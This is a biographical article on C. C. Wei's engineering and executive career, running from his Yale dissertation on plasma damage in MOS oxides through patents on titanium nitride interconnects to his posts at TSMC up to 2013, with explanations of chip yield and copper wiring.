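# The career of C. C. Wei, chairman and chief executive of TSMC

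## Education in Taiwan and at Yale, and the chipmaking terms his career requires

C. C. Wei (Che-Chia Wei, born 1953) is a Taiwanese electrical engineer who runs Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. He has been its chief executive since 2018 and its chairman since 2024. Before that, he worked on manufacturing technology at three other chip companies for thirteen years, then spent twenty years at TSMC in jobs that included running factories, working with customers and sharing top executive posts. His 1985 doctorate from Yale University was also about manufacturing, specifically the damage that a common production step does to transistors.

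| Period | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| From 1985 | Texas Instruments | Member of technical staff, research and development |
| 1989–1993 | SGS-Thomson (now STMicroelectronics), Texas | Senior manager, logic and SRAM technology development |
| Until early 1998 | Chartered Semiconductor Manufacturing, Singapore | Senior vice president of technology |
| 1998–2005 | TSMC | Vice president, with several posts in factories and operations, including the South Site |
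| 2005–2008 | TSMC | Senior vice president, Operations I |
| 2008–2009 | TSMC | Senior vice president, Mainstream Technology Business |
| 2009–2012 | TSMC | Senior vice president, Business Development |
| March 2012 – November 2013 | TSMC | Executive vice president and co-chief operating officer |
| November 2013 – June 2018 | TSMC | President and co-CEO |
| June 2018 – June 2024 | TSMC | Chief executive and vice chairman |
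| Since June 2024 | TSMC | Chairman and chief executive |

(SRAM, static random-access memory, is a fast memory whose standard cell uses six transistors. The "co-" posts are ones in which two or three executives shared a rank, each running part of the company under its founder and chairman, Morris Chang.)

The dates from 1998 onward come from TSMC's *Board Structure*, an investor page. Earlier dates come mostly from TSMC (1998), the press release about his hiring, which gives no starting date for his job at Chartered. TSMC's *Executives* lists his South Site post, in southern Taiwan, without a date. Wei has sat on the board since June 2017, and TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* (2026) lists his current term as ending in June 2027.

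TSMC's records differ from Wei's own account on one point, when he ran the company's Mainstream Technology business. In a February 2024 speech at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University (NYCU), the successor to the university where he first studied, Wei said he ran it when he joined TSMC in 1998, according to the text in NYCU's *Acknowledging Excellence*. TSMC dates that post to 2008. The table uses TSMC's date because an employer's records are good evidence for titles and dates, and Wei was probably condensing a decade of factory jobs in his speech.

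### Transistors, wafers and foundries

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries a great many transistors, which are electrical switches with no moving parts. Modern transistors use a metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) structure, in which a thin insulating layer of silicon dioxide separates the silicon from a gate made of metal or polysilicon. The oxide blocks current from the gate, but the gate's electric field passes through it. In an n-channel transistor, a positive gate voltage draws electrons to the silicon surface until they form a conducting channel between two contacts, the source and the drain. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which this channel forms.

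Transistors of the same design have to switch at nearly the same threshold voltage, or the circuit fails. The oxide matters because charge trapped in it can shift that threshold. The charge acts on the silicon much like a gate voltage that can't be turned off.

A fab is a factory that makes chips, many at a time, on thin silicon discs called wafers. Wafers are named by their diameter, and the common sizes in Wei's career were 6, 8 and 12 inches. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one. To turn a blank wafer into finished chips, the fab grows or deposits a thin film, prints a pattern on it with light, cuts the pattern into the film, alters the exposed silicon, and repeats the cycle many times. The full recipe for one generation of chips is called a process technology and is named after a nominal feature size, such as 0.13 micron (130 nanometres).

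Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A fab spends about as much on a bad wafer as on a good one, so the cost of each working chip depends on yield. Suppose a wafer costs $3,000 to process and holds 400 chips. If all of them work, each costs $7.50. If 300 work, the yield is 75% and each working chip costs $10.

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and sells none of its own. In 1998 TSMC described itself as the largest dedicated foundry in the world, with processes for logic, memory and mixed analogue-digital chips. Customers pay a foundry for a process technology that performs as promised, at a good yield and on time, so the people who develop processes and run fabs are close to the centre of the business.

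### From Hsinchu to Yale

Wei entered National Chiao Tung University, in the Taiwanese city of Hsinchu, in 1971 to study electronics engineering. He earned his bachelor's degree in 1975 and then a master's there. Wu Ching-yuan, who had taught him electromagnetism in his second year, supervised his master's thesis. Wei did his research in the university's semiconductor laboratory. In a 2024 speech at NYCU, he recalled that the public paid little attention to semiconductors at the time.

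Wei went to Yale for his doctorate, partly to work with Tso-Ping Ma, an electrical engineer who had grown up in Taiwan and earned his Yale doctorate in 1974. Ma wrote his dissertation on electronic defects in MOS devices, and he continued to study the oxide and its boundary with silicon in the laboratory he ran.

Wei described that training to Yale students in October 2023, when he came back to collect an alumni medal. According to Yale Daily News' *Taiwan Semiconductor CEO C.C. Wei speaks at the Yale Science Building*, he said that Ma, who had died two years before, was patient and instructive and had taught him how to do research. He added, "He also showed me how to write a good paper." That remark is more specific than the praise people usually give their teachers on such occasions, and it fits Wei's later record. TSMC credited him with more than 30 publications by the time it hired him,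 after a career spent mostly in industry.

### The dissertation: how plasma damages an oxide

Wei's dissertation, *RF Plasma Damage in MOS Structures*, examined the radiation damage that a radio-frequency (RF) plasma causes in MOS capacitors. An RF plasma is a gas that an alternating voltage has partly split into ions and electrons.

Chipmakers etch with plasma because they need to cut narrow lines. A liquid etchant cuts sideways under the protective mask about as fast as it cuts downward, which is tolerable for a line ten microns wide but ruins one that is barely wider than the film is thick. In a plasma etcher, the voltage between the plasma and the wafer drives positive ions straight down onto the surface, so the cut has steep walls. A Bell Labs paper, *Reactive-sputter etching-induced damage in MOS devices for VLSI/ULSI circuits* (1986), rated one such technique the most directional of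 the plasma methods and therefore very important for features under a micron. The paper was about the damage that the technique's high-energy ions and intense radiation do to thin gate oxides.

Maw-Rong Chin, another of Ma's doctoral students, finished four years before Wei and described in detail how Ma's laboratory understood this damage. *RF Plasma Annealing on MOS Structures* (Chin, 1981) reviews the physics and then reports experiments on repairing the damage. Chin's experiments give a fair idea of the problem that Wei took on.

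The ions do much of the cutting. Enigmatic Consulting's *Plasma Damage* places most of their direct damage near the surface, but they can also cause deeper damage indirectly. An ion that reaches the oxide takes an electron from it, and in one model that Chin describes, this can free a positive impurity, such as sodium, to drift into the oxide. Ions and electrons may also arrive unevenly across a patterned wafer and charge parts of it.

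Photons go deeper. A plasma emits far-ultraviolet light and X-rays, and a photon with more than about 9 electronvolts of energy can knock an electron loose inside silicon dioxide. The electron leaves a hole, a vacancy that acts as a positive charge. Many of these electron-hole pairs recombine, but others separate because electrons move through the oxide more than a million times as easily as holes do (Chin gives mobilities of 20 to 40 against roughly 10⁻⁵ cm²/V·s). The electrons drain away while the holes remain, and defects capture some of the holes, especially within about 5 nanometres of the silicon. This leaves a positive charge in the oxide after the plasma is off. A voltage across the oxide during the exposure increases that charge by pulling the pairs apart before they recombine.

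Radiation also creates surface states at the boundary between oxide and silicon. These defects can capture an electron from the silicon and release it again, which shifts the threshold voltage and weakens the transistor's response to its gate. In 1981, researchers still disagreed about how surface states form. Some thought radiation broke bonds involving hydrogen left over from moisture or later processing. Others attributed the states to silicon-oxygen bonds that were strained from the start, or to holes arriving at the boundary. Chin thought each idea had some experimental support but none could explain all the results. For instance, the hydrogen explanation was hard to reconcile with the finding that oxides thinner than 5 nanometres showed no new surface states.

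Experimenters detect the damage by making a MOS capacitor, a dot of metal on oxidised silicon, and plotting its capacitance against the voltage on the metal. In Chin's capacitors, the silicon's mobile charges are positive. A negative voltage pulls those charges against the oxide, and the measured capacitance is that of the oxide alone. As the voltage rises, it pushes the charges back, the emptied silicon acts as extra insulation, and the capacitance falls. Positive charge trapped in the oxide helps push them back, so the capacitance falls at a more negative voltage and the whole curve shifts in that direction. Surface states also change the curve's shape. Chin measured the capacitance at 1 megahertz and also with a very slow voltage sweep, which gives the surface states time to fill and empty.

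The size of the sideways shift gives the amount of charge. Experimenters read it at the flatband voltage, the point at which there is no electric field in the silicon:

$$\Delta V_{FB} = -\frac{\bar{x}}{d}\cdot\frac{Q}{C_{ox}}$$

Here $Q$ is the trapped charge per unit area, $C_{ox}$ is the oxide's capacitance per unit area, $d$ is the oxide's thickness, and $\bar{x}$ is the average distance of the charge from the metal. Charge has its full effect when it is right beside the silicon ($\bar{x}=d$) and no effect when it is beside the metal.

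As an illustration with round numbers that are not Wei's data, suppose an oxide 20 nanometres thick holds 10¹² positive charges per square centimetre next to the silicon. At 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs each, the charges total 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ coulombs per square centimetre. The oxide's capacitance is about 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ farads per square centimetre. Dividing the charge by the capacitance gives a voltage shift of about 0.9 volts, which is negative because the charge is positive. This is only about one trapped charge for every 700 atoms at the silicon surface, but with that shift, an n-channel transistor designed to turn on at 0.7 volts would be on with no gate voltage.

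Chin found that gamma rays shifted the curve of one capacitor by −3 volts, which corresponded to 1.1 × 10¹² charges per square centimetre. The charge is nearly the same as in the example, but the shift is three times as large because the oxide was thicker. The formula implies a thickness of just under 60 nanometres, and one batch of Chin's capacitors had oxides of about 60 nanometres.

Heat can undo much of this damage. Heating the chip to between 300 and 450 °C in a mixture of hydrogen and an inert gas usually removes both the oxide charge and the surface states. It does not reliably remove neutral traps, which are defects that carry no charge at first and so leave the ordinary capacitance curve unchanged, but can catch electrons later while the chip is in use. Chin heated an irradiated sample to 425 °C for half an hour. The 3-volt shift disappeared, but when Chin then forced electrons into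 the oxide, a substantial number of neutral traps turned up. The study *Radiation damage in silicon dioxide films exposed to reactive ion etching* found that traps from one etching plasma went away only at 600 °C or more. It applied that heat before the metal was added. A fab often cannot use that much heat, because aluminium wiring and silicon begin to mix significantly above about 400 °C. A chip could therefore pass its electrical test and leave the factory still damaged.

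Ma's laboratory was trying to get around that limit with plasma itself. Ma and a co-author had introduced the method in 1978, and the US Army Research Office paid for Chin's work on it. In one of Chin's capacitors, five minutes in the plasma removed all of the oxide charge and surface states that X-rays had caused. Chin then applied X-rays, an RF voltage and heat separately, and found that the repair depended on all three acting together. Adding the X-rays and voltage to the heat lowered the energy barrier to removing the oxide charge from 0.375 to 0.128 electronvolts.

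However, the treatment worked best in a narrow range of gas pressures, between 1 and 10 microns of mercury. Above that range, the plasma caused damage faster than it repaired it. Some wafers came out worse than they went in when they were tilted in the chamber or when the electrodes were less than five inches apart. Chin could not fully explain the effect of the electrode spacing.

Wei's work on plasma damage addressed the other half of a problem that his laboratory had encountered in its own equipment. Manufacturers faced the same problem on every wafer they etched this way. Texas Instruments hired him the year he graduated, and TSMC later listed his research areas there as process technology and reliability. Plasma damage involves both.

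## Process engineer at Texas Instruments, SGS-Thomson and Chartered Semiconductor, 1985 to 1998

Wei joined Texas Instruments in 1985 as a member of technical staff, an ordinary title for a research engineer, and moved to SGS-Thomson in 1989. His best-documented engineering work dates from his four years at Texas Instruments, when he and his colleagues found a way to connect neighbouring transistors using a film that chipmakers had been producing as a by-product and discarding.

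### The problem of short wires

By the mid-1980s, the leading chips used complementary MOS (CMOS) circuits, which pair n-channel transistors with p-channel ones. The source and drain of an n-channel transistor are patches of silicon containing an impurity such as phosphorus, and those of a p-channel transistor usually contain boron. Even an inverter, the simplest CMOS circuit, needs one connection between the drains of its two transistors and another from those drains to the gates of the next stage.

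Fabs usually connected transistors by covering them with a thick layer of glass, cutting a contact hole down to each connection point, and running a metal line between the holes. Every hole took up area. A local interconnect instead joins neighbouring transistors with a thin conducting layer, without using the main metal wiring above them.

*Process for patterning local interconnects*, the 1987 patent that names Wei as an inventor alongside Holloway, Tang and others, explains why existing local interconnects were hard to make. To make a buried contact, the fab cuts windows in the gate oxide before depositing the gate polysilicon, so that the same polysilicon also touches a source or drain. This requires patterning the gate oxide, the fragile layer that Wei had studied at Yale. Impurities also spread between the polysilicon and the silicon below. Polysilicon containing phosphorus works only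 for n-channel transistors, because it forms a diode with the boron-treated silicon of a p-channel transistor.

Hewlett-Packard had published another method in 1984, in which engineers deposited titanium, laid strips of silicon on top, and heated the wafer until the two reacted to form titanium silicide, which conducts well. Texas Instruments had tried a version with the silicon strips underneath. Both methods needed an extra layer, and the silicon strips tended to break at the foot of a gate. Some processes therefore made the strips as thick as 250 nanometres, which left a bumpier surface for the layers above. Worse, boron and phosphorus travel easily through titanium silicide, so a strap between the two kinds of transistor could carry each impurity into the wrong transistor.

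### Titanium nitride as wiring

Fabs were already putting titanium silicide on gates, sources and drains to lower their resistance. They coated the whole wafer with titanium and heated it in nitrogen. Silicide formed only where the titanium touched silicon, and the fab then stripped the leftover film from the oxide. Haken and Holloway, in *VLSI local interconnect structure*, recognised that much of this film was titanium nitride, not unreacted titanium as engineers had thought. (VLSI, very-large-scale integration, was the period's term for the densest chips.) Titanium nitride conducts electricity and blocks the spread of boron and phosphorus, so a fab could make its local wiring by leaving some of the film in place.

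The basic process has four steps:

1. Sputter titanium over the wafer at room temperature to a thickness of 900 angstroms, or 90 nanometres. Sputtering knocks atoms off a block of metal so that they settle on the wafer.
2. Heat the wafer to 675 °C for 30 minutes in nitrogen and argon. Titanium silicide forms where the titanium touches silicon, and titanium nitride forms elsewhere.
3. Protect the places where wires should go, and etch away the rest of the nitride.
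4. Heat the wafer again, to about 800 °C for 30 minutes in argon, to bring the silicide's resistance down.

The difficult step was the third, removing the unwanted nitride without damaging the silicide. In the team's tests, a plasma of carbon tetrafluoride and helium removed 80 to 90% of the nitride, and nine minutes in a bath of hydrogen peroxide and ammonium hydroxide removed the rest. But the plasma etched nitride only about 2.5 times as fast as silicide, so it also took 20 to 30 nanometres off the silicide, which raised its resistance by 15 to 20%.

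Holloway and colleagues preferred to pattern the film before the first heating. They laid 100 nanometres of silicon oxide over the titanium wherever they wanted a wire. During the heating, the covered titanium took up oxygen from this mask and became hard to etch, while the exposed titanium over the oxide turned to nitride as before. A standard cleaning solution then dissolved the exposed nitride and left the wires, so the nitride needed no plasma etch. They thought this version might be the best suited to a factory. They did not know exactly what the wires were made of after furnace heating, but suggested a mixture of titanium with its oxides, nitride or silicide. Their experiments showed that the wires kept most or all of the useful properties of the nitride ones.

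### Resistance, density and speed

Engineers describe a thin film by its sheet resistance, $R_s$, in ohms per square. Any square of the same film has the same resistance from one edge to the opposite one, whatever its size, because a longer path raises the resistance exactly as much as a wider one lowers it. The resistance of a wire is then

$$R = R_s \times \frac{L}{W}$$

where $L$ is its length and $W$ its width. Tang, Wei and colleagues (1987), in *Titanium nitride local interconnect technology for VLSI*, reported a nitride layer 0.1 micron thick with a sheet resistance below 10 ohms per square. A wire 5 microns long and 1 micron wide is five squares in a row, so its resistance is below 50 ohms. That hardly matters next to a small transistor, which has a resistance of thousands of ohms even when it is on. A wire of the same width running a millimetre across the chip would be 1,000 squares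 long and could reach 10,000 ohms. The film was good for short connections and poor for long ones. Haken and Holloway had expected one to five ohms per square, or even less, so the paper's figure is the safer one to use.

The gain in density is easiest to see in SRAM. A standard cell has six transistors. Four of them form two inverters that store one bit, each with its output connected to the other's input so that each holds the other in its present state. The other two connect the cell to the lines that read and write it. In the conventional layout, two metal jumpers made the cross-connections between the inverters and took up a lot of space. Replacing them with nitride wires raised the packing density by 25%.

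That 25% comes from comparing two drawings with the same minimum dimensions. It is a fair measure of the layout, but it doesn't show whether a fab could make the cell reliably. Better evidence of that is a 16K SRAM that Tang and colleagues built with nitride cross-connections. The design calls for 32,768 of these connections, two in each of its 16,384 cells. The team also built another type of memory with nearly half a million one-micron transistors, and projected a 256K SRAM with an area of less than 80,000 square mils, about 52 square millimetres.

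The nitride also made circuits faster. A metal contact normally has to sit entirely within the source or drain, which must be large enough to allow for misalignment. With a nitride pad underneath, the contact could overlap the neighbouring oxide, so the source and drain could shrink to the smallest size the process allowed. A smaller source or drain stores less charge, so the circuit switches sooner. Tang and colleagues reported that this cut the delay through a one-micron inverter by 20 to 25%.

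### Wei's share of the credit

Judging by the patents, Wei did not invent the titanium nitride interconnect. The parent patent, which covers the central idea, names only Roger Haken and Thomas Holloway. Wei is one of five inventors on the follow-up patent about patterning, with Holloway, Thomas Tang, Haken and David Bell. Its main addition is the oxide mask, which matters a great deal if the process is to be used in manufacturing.

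He was also the second of six authors on the journal paper and one of four inventors on a patent for the memory cell. The patent, *SRAM with local interconnect* (Google Patents), describes another benefit of the cell, which needs the metal layers only for power and signal lines and so gives chip designers more freedom when they put memory next to logic. Neither the patents nor the paper's abstract specify each person's contribution. Wei's place as second author suggests he played a substantial part in the paper, and Tang is a co-inventor on 12 of his patents, so the two probably worked together closely. It is fair to say that Wei helped turn his colleagues' idea into a process that made working chips.

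### SGS-Thomson, 1989 to 1993

Wei spent the next four years at SGS-Thomson, the European chipmaker now called STMicroelectronics. TSMC's board biography lists him as senior manager for logic and SRAM technology development, in Texas, and its executive biography matches. Some accounts wrongly call him a senior vice president at SGS-Thomson, a post he held at his next employer, Chartered. The error probably arose because TSMC's biographies list the two jobs next to each other.

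The scope of Wei's job at SGS-Thomson is a little less certain. TSMC's 1998 announcement described him as "in charge of the development of process technology" there, which could mean for the whole company. Later biographies limit his role to logic and SRAM. The narrower description is more likely to be right, since it comes with a specific title, and the announcement may have overstated his role because it was introducing a new vice president to the public. The narrower description also fits his earlier work on memory cells at Texas Instruments.

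*Method for forming a metal contact*, an SGS-Thomson patent by Chen, Liou and colleagues, is one example of the work. It describes a way to fill contact holes with aluminium. As holes get narrower, metal can build up around the mouth and close it before the bottom is full, leaving a void that raises the resistance of the contact and may eventually break it. According to the abstract in the European Patent Office's *Method for forming a metal contact* (1992), the solution was to deposit some or all of the aluminium slowly, at a temperature that lets the atoms move along the surface. The atoms then tend to fill the hole without leaving voids. Wei was again one of five inventors. The company filed the US application in November 1990.

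### Chartered Semiconductor, until 1998

Chartered Semiconductor Manufacturing was a foundry in Singapore that competed with TSMC. As its senior vice president of technology, Wei ran four departments: research and development, quality assurance, customer engineering, and dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which is denser than SRAM and stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. Judging by his earlier titles, customer engineering was new to him. A foundry's customer engineers help outside designers get their chips to work in the foundry's process, and handle complaints when they don't. Wei also sat on the boards of two Singapore research institutes, the Institute of Microelectronics and the Institute of Materials Research and Engineering.

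The 1998 announcement, TSMC's current biographies and TSMC (1999), a list of the company's officers, give no starting date for Wei's job at Chartered. Patent Leaderboard's *Che-Chia Wei*, a compilation of US patent records, credits him with seven patents belonging to Chartered. One is probably a memory-cell patent of January 1996, because his two co-inventors on it appear nowhere else on his list. Patents take time to examine, so Wei had probably joined Chartered by 1995. He could have gone straight there from SGS-Thomson in 1993.

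At Chartered, he returned to the subject of his first patent. *Method for making electrical local interconnects* (Chan, Seah and colleagues, 1997) describes a way to make local wiring with the silicides of refractory metals (metals with very high melting points, such as titanium). The Patent Office granted it to Wei and three other inventors on 29 April 1997, just over ten years after the patterning patent from Texas Instruments. Wei's other patents with Lap Chan, a frequent co-inventor in these years, include a contact for transistors built on an insulating layer and a link that customers could program after the chip was made. There is much less evidence about how well he ran his departments. TSMC's announcement lists his duties at Chartered but no results, such as yields or new processes brought into production.

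### Thirty-five patents or fifty

When TSMC hired Wei in 1998, it credited him with 35 US patents. Patent Leaderboard now lists 50. Timing explains most of the difference, as this breakdown of the list shows.

| | Patents |
|---|---|
| Granted by 2 February 1998, the date of TSMC's announcement | 37 |
| Granted later, from November 1998 to September 2003 | 13 |
| **Total** | **50** |
| Belonging to STMicroelectronics | 29 |
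| Belonging to Texas Instruments | 14 |
| Belonging to Chartered | 7 |

None of Wei's 50 patents belongs to TSMC. The 13 later grants came from work for earlier employers, and some took many years. *Method for fabricating interlevel contacts of aluminum/refractory metal alloys* (Chen, Dixit and colleagues, 2003) was granted ten years after Wei left SGS-Thomson. Companies also file follow-up applications on the same invention. The title "Method for forming a metal contact" appears on Wei's list in 1992, 1999 and 2001, so the 50 patents cover fewer than 50 separate inventions.

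That leaves the count for February 1998 two patents too high. By Patent Leaderboard's dates, Wei had exactly 35 patents from 11 March 1997 until 29 April, when he gained another, and he gained one more in October. The two figures would both be correct if TSMC's press office worked from a CV he had last updated in spring 1997.

Wei was an inventor on the patents, but his employers owned the rights, so TSMC's announcement was imprecise in saying that he "owns" them. Patent Leaderboard and its companion page list no co-inventor on 11 of the 50. His work was consistent, with the word "contact" or "interconnect" appearing in 28 of the 50 titles. His papers are harder to check because TSMC counted them without listing them.

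## Factories, yield and customers at TSMC, 1998 to 2018

TSMC announced Wei's appointment as a vice president on 2 February 1998, and he ran factories for the next eleven years. TSMC's *Form 20-F* (2004), an annual filing with the US securities regulator, has the most exact dates for the first half of that period. Wei ran the North Sites from February 1998, the South Sites from April 2000 and a division called Operations I from January 2002. TSMC's later biographies date Operations I from 2005, but they also list him as a senior vice president there, so he was probably promoted that year without changing jobs. The filing also dates his job at Chartered from 1993, so he went there straight from SGS-Thomson.

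### Running the fabs

Most of TSMC's fabs were in Hsinchu, in northern Taiwan. They ran day and night, and staff worked twelve-hour shifts for two days, then took two days off. At any moment, a fab like these had more than a hundred products at various stages of completion.

Most of a fab's costs stay the same however many wafers it makes, so its managers need to run it near full capacity. Wei moved to the South Sites near the top of a boom. In 2000, TSMC used 106% of its rated capacity, which is possible because the rating allows for some downtime. In 2001 it used 51%, and its gross margin fell from 47% to 27%.

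The southern fab, Fab 6, kept growing through the slump. It opened in 2000 and could process 32,000 8-inch wafers a month by the end of that year and 63,500 by the end of 2003. Fab 6 and Fab 12 in Hsinchu, the company's first 12-inch fab, were then the only TSMC fabs making 0.13-micron chips in volume.

In 2002, TSMC split its factories into two divisions, Operations I under Wei and Operations II under Mark Liu, an engineer who had joined the company in 1993. The filing does not list the fabs in each division. Wei probably kept Fab 6 and Liu probably kept Fab 12, since each had just been running that site.

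### Copper wiring at 0.13 micron

TSMC spent the late 1990s closing the gap with the US industry's technology roadmap. According to Microprocessor Report (2000), it was two years behind at 0.35 micron, caught up at 0.18 and intended to be well ahead at 0.15 and 0.13. At 0.13 micron, it also had to switch its wiring from aluminium to copper.

The reason was signal delay, which grows with the product of a wire's resistance and capacitance. If a wire's width and thickness shrink in proportion from 0.18 to 0.13 micron, its cross-section falls by almost half and each millimetre has about 1.9 times the resistance. Transistors get faster as they shrink, so the wires begin to limit the chip's speed.

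Copper has a resistivity of about 1.7 microohm-centimetres, against 2.7 for aluminium. Switching metals therefore cancels most of the increase:

$$\left(\frac{0.18}{0.13}\right)^2 \times \frac{1.7}{2.7} \approx 1.2$$

A better insulator between the wires can offset the remaining increase in delay. Silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of 3.9. Replacing it with a "low-k" material at about 2.9 cuts the capacitance by a quarter and brings the delay to about 0.9 times its old value. Real copper wires gain somewhat less because part of each wire has to be a lining of another metal.

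Copper is hard to etch. Chlorine plasma turns aluminium into a gas that pumps can remove, but copper's chlorides stay on the wafer at ordinary processing temperatures. Engineers therefore etch a trench in the insulator first, then line it with a barrier, fill it with copper by electroplating and polish away the excess. The barrier is needed because copper spreads easily through silicon dioxide and ruins transistors if it reaches them.

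Each step can spoil a chip. A gap in the barrier lets copper out, a void in the filling can break the wire, and too much polishing leaves the wire thin. Low-k insulators are weaker than silicon dioxide and may crack or peel during polishing. Wei had worked on closely related problems before, at Texas Instruments on blocking the spread of impurities and at SGS-Thomson on filling holes without voids.

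Douglas Yu, not Wei, led the development of the process, according to *余振華校友為臺灣扎技術的根 獲總統科學獎*, a profile of Yu by his old university, National Tsing Hua University. TSMC had considered buying the technology from IBM but decided to develop its own, and Yu took fewer than 40 researchers to the southern city of Tainan for a year and a half. A rival chose to buy the technology, and every morning before the day's meeting, Yu's team checked whether the rival had succeeded.

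TSMC began significant commercial production at 0.13 micron in 2002, and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University (NYCU) credits Wei with leading the team that improved the yield in 2003. NYCU gives no yield figures and does not say which defects the team removed. Foundries rarely publish yields because customers and competitors could use them.

### What a better yield is worth

A simple model shows how much was at stake. Suppose that fatal defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of $D$ per square centimetre, and that one is enough to kill a chip. A chip of area $A$ then has $AD$ fatal defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

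$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

If defects fall from 0.5 to 0.2 per square centimetre, the yield for a chip of one square centimetre rises from 61% to 82%. An 8-inch wafer holds about 280 such chips, so the number of working chips per wafer rises from 170 to 229. If the wafer costs $3,000 to process, the cost of a working chip falls from about $17.60 to $13.10. The fab gets 35% more working chips from the same machines.

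Large chips gain more from the same improvement. At two square centimetres, the yield rises from 37% to 67%, which is 82% more working chips. Real defects tend to cluster, so the formula underestimates the yield of large chips, but they still gain more. TSMC's customers then included Nvidia, which designs graphics chips, and Altera, which makes large programmable ones. Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so much of the saving goes to the customer at first, and the foundry benefits when that customer brings it the next design.

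### How rivals fared

By April 2003, TSMC had shipped more than 100,000 wafers (8-inch equivalents) at 0.13 micron, and customers had completed over 230 designs for the process (TSMC, 2003). The number of designs reached 400 by the end of the year, according to TSMC's *Annual Report 2003*. TSMC also described itself as the first foundry to make low-k chips in volume, but gave inconsistent dates. In its April 2003 announcement, it said low-k chips were already in volume production, while in its 2004 filing it dated the announcement of commercial production to February 2004.

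According to National Tsing Hua University's profile of Yu, TSMC left its rivals far behind, and NYCU likewise writes that the yield work gave TSMC an edge. The rival that bought its technology was probably United Microelectronics (UMC), another Hsinchu foundry, which joined a development programme with IBM and the German chipmaker Infineon in 2000.

The shipments and designs are strong evidence that the process succeeded, but weaker evidence for the effect of Wei's yield work, because there are no rivals' yields to compare. TSMC's profit more than doubled in 2003, but the whole industry was recovering, and the company's use of its capacity rose from 73% to 89%. Its share of dedicated foundries' revenue fell from 56% to 53%, but that share covers every generation of chip, so it is only weak evidence against the claim about 0.13 micron.

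### New products for old fabs

On 1 March 2008, TSMC reorganised its two operations divisions into business units, which absorbed some of the company's marketing staff and became fully accountable for their financial results (TSMC, 2008). Liu took the Advanced Technology Business and Wei the Mainstream Technology Business, which ran the 6-inch and 8-inch fabs. (The mainstream unit was new, so Wei can't have been running it in 1998, the date in his speech at NYCU.) Both men reported to Rick Tsai, who had succeeded Chang as chief executive in 2005. Wei now had to find profitable work for his fabs as well as run them. He also sat on the board of TSMC's Chinese subsidiary, which had an 8-inch fab near Shanghai.

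An old fab can make wafers cheaply because the company has already written off its equipment. In 2003, TSMC's depreciation and amortisation came to NT$69 billion, about a third of its sales. But the customers who first filled an old fab move on to smaller transistors.

The solution is to find products that gain little from smaller transistors. A fingerprint reader has to cover much of a fingertip, so a newer process can't shrink it much. Micro-electromechanical systems (MEMS) are chips with moving parts, such as a tiny weight on silicon springs that measures acceleration. The weight has to be big enough to move measurably. Many car chips handle voltages that would destroy the thin oxide of an advanced transistor. Carmakers also want the same part, made in the same way, for many years.

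A fab still has to adapt its process for each of these. For a MEMS chip, it adds an etch that frees the moving part. For an image sensor, it builds light-sensitive diodes into the silicon and puts colour filters on top. For higher voltages, it makes transistors with thicker oxides and more space between their parts. These steps are difficult to get right, but the fab can do most of them with machines it already owns.

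Wei listed fingerprint recognition, MEMS, wearable and optical sensors, and car chips as the markets he explored in this job. The timing fits best for MEMS, which appears in TSMC's list of special processes for 2008 but not for 2007. Image sensors were already an established business. In its 2004 filing, TSMC called itself the leading foundry for them and also listed high-voltage processes of up to 100 volts.

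Other products came later. Fingerprint readers became common in phones only after Apple put one in the iPhone in 2013, four years after Wei left the post. TSMC said in its report for 2013 that a 90-nanometre process with built-in flash memory had qualified for use in cars and would go into production in 2014. Wei may well have started some of this work in 2008 and continued it in more senior jobs, but he can't have built all of these businesses in the twenty months he ran the mainstream fabs.

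### From 12,000 staff to 60 or 70

Chang took back the chief executive's job from Tsai on 12 June 2009, during the global recession. On 27 October, TSMC (2009) announced that Liu would run the 12-inch fabs and that Wei would head a new Business Development Organization, which left him with no factories to run. Two other managers kept the 6-inch and 8-inch fabs and reported to Chang.

In his 2024 speech at NYCU, Chang recalled that Wei had led 12,000 employees in the fabs and willingly moved to a team of 60 or 70. Those 12,000 would have been a large part of TSMC, which had 20,202 employees at the end of 2006.

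The small team dealt with a problem all foundries have. Customers seldom order far ahead because their own products change quickly, but a foundry has to choose its next process and build its next fab years in advance. A 12-inch fab already cost about $2.4 billion in 2002. Somebody therefore has to find out what customers will need before they order it, and tell the researchers and the factories. A few customers matter a great deal here, because the ten largest accounted for 54% of TSMC's sales in 2003.

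TSMC's worldwide sales and marketing organisation had its own account managers and was still separate from business development in 2012. Wei described his own task as understanding what customers required and making sure they succeeded. He did not name any customers or contracts, so it is hard to say how well the new group did under him.

Chang thought highly of the move. He told the audience at NYCU that Wei, after six years as chief executive, had proved to be "a CEO with the most comprehensive preparation". He reasoned that a company making customised products depends on research, manufacturing and business development working together, and that Wei had worked in all three.

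In praising Wei's preparation, Chang was also praising his own planning, because he had created the business development group, chosen Wei to run it and later put him forward for the top job. He made the remarks at a ceremony in Wei's honour.

Broad experience may have helped Wei a good deal, but there are two further reasons not to overstate its importance. Wei never headed research and development at TSMC. His research posts were at his earlier employers, and at TSMC he probably came closest to research when bringing new processes into production. Rick Tsai also had broad experience. He had helped to run a fab, headed operations, been president of an affiliated chipmaker and led worldwide sales before he became chief executive, but Chang still replaced him after four years.

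### Sharing the top jobs

On 2 March 2012, the board made Wei, Liu and Shang-yi Chiang executive vice presidents and co-chief operating officers. Chiang, TSMC's head of research, had left in 2006 to look after his father and returned in 2009. The three men came from business development, factories and research, the three groups that Chang later described as crucial.

The three men oversaw every part of TSMC except finance and legal affairs, which reported directly to Chang (TSMC, 2012). The company's organisation chart places the research, factory, sales, planning and personnel departments under a single "Co-COO Office" and does not divide them among its members.

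Chiang retired at the start of November 2013 and became an adviser to Chang. On 12 November, the board appointed Liu and Wei as presidents and co-chief executives, and Chang, then 82, gave up the title of chief executive for the second time.

| From | Wei | Liu | Chiang | Chang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Business development | 12-inch fabs | Research, from late 2009 | Chairman and chief executive, with the older fabs reporting to him |
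| March 2012 | Co-chief operating officer | Co-chief operating officer | Co-chief operating officer | Chairman and chief executive, with direct control of finance and legal |
| November 2013 | President and co-CEO | President and co-CEO | Retired, adviser to Chang | Chairman, with direct control of finance and legal |

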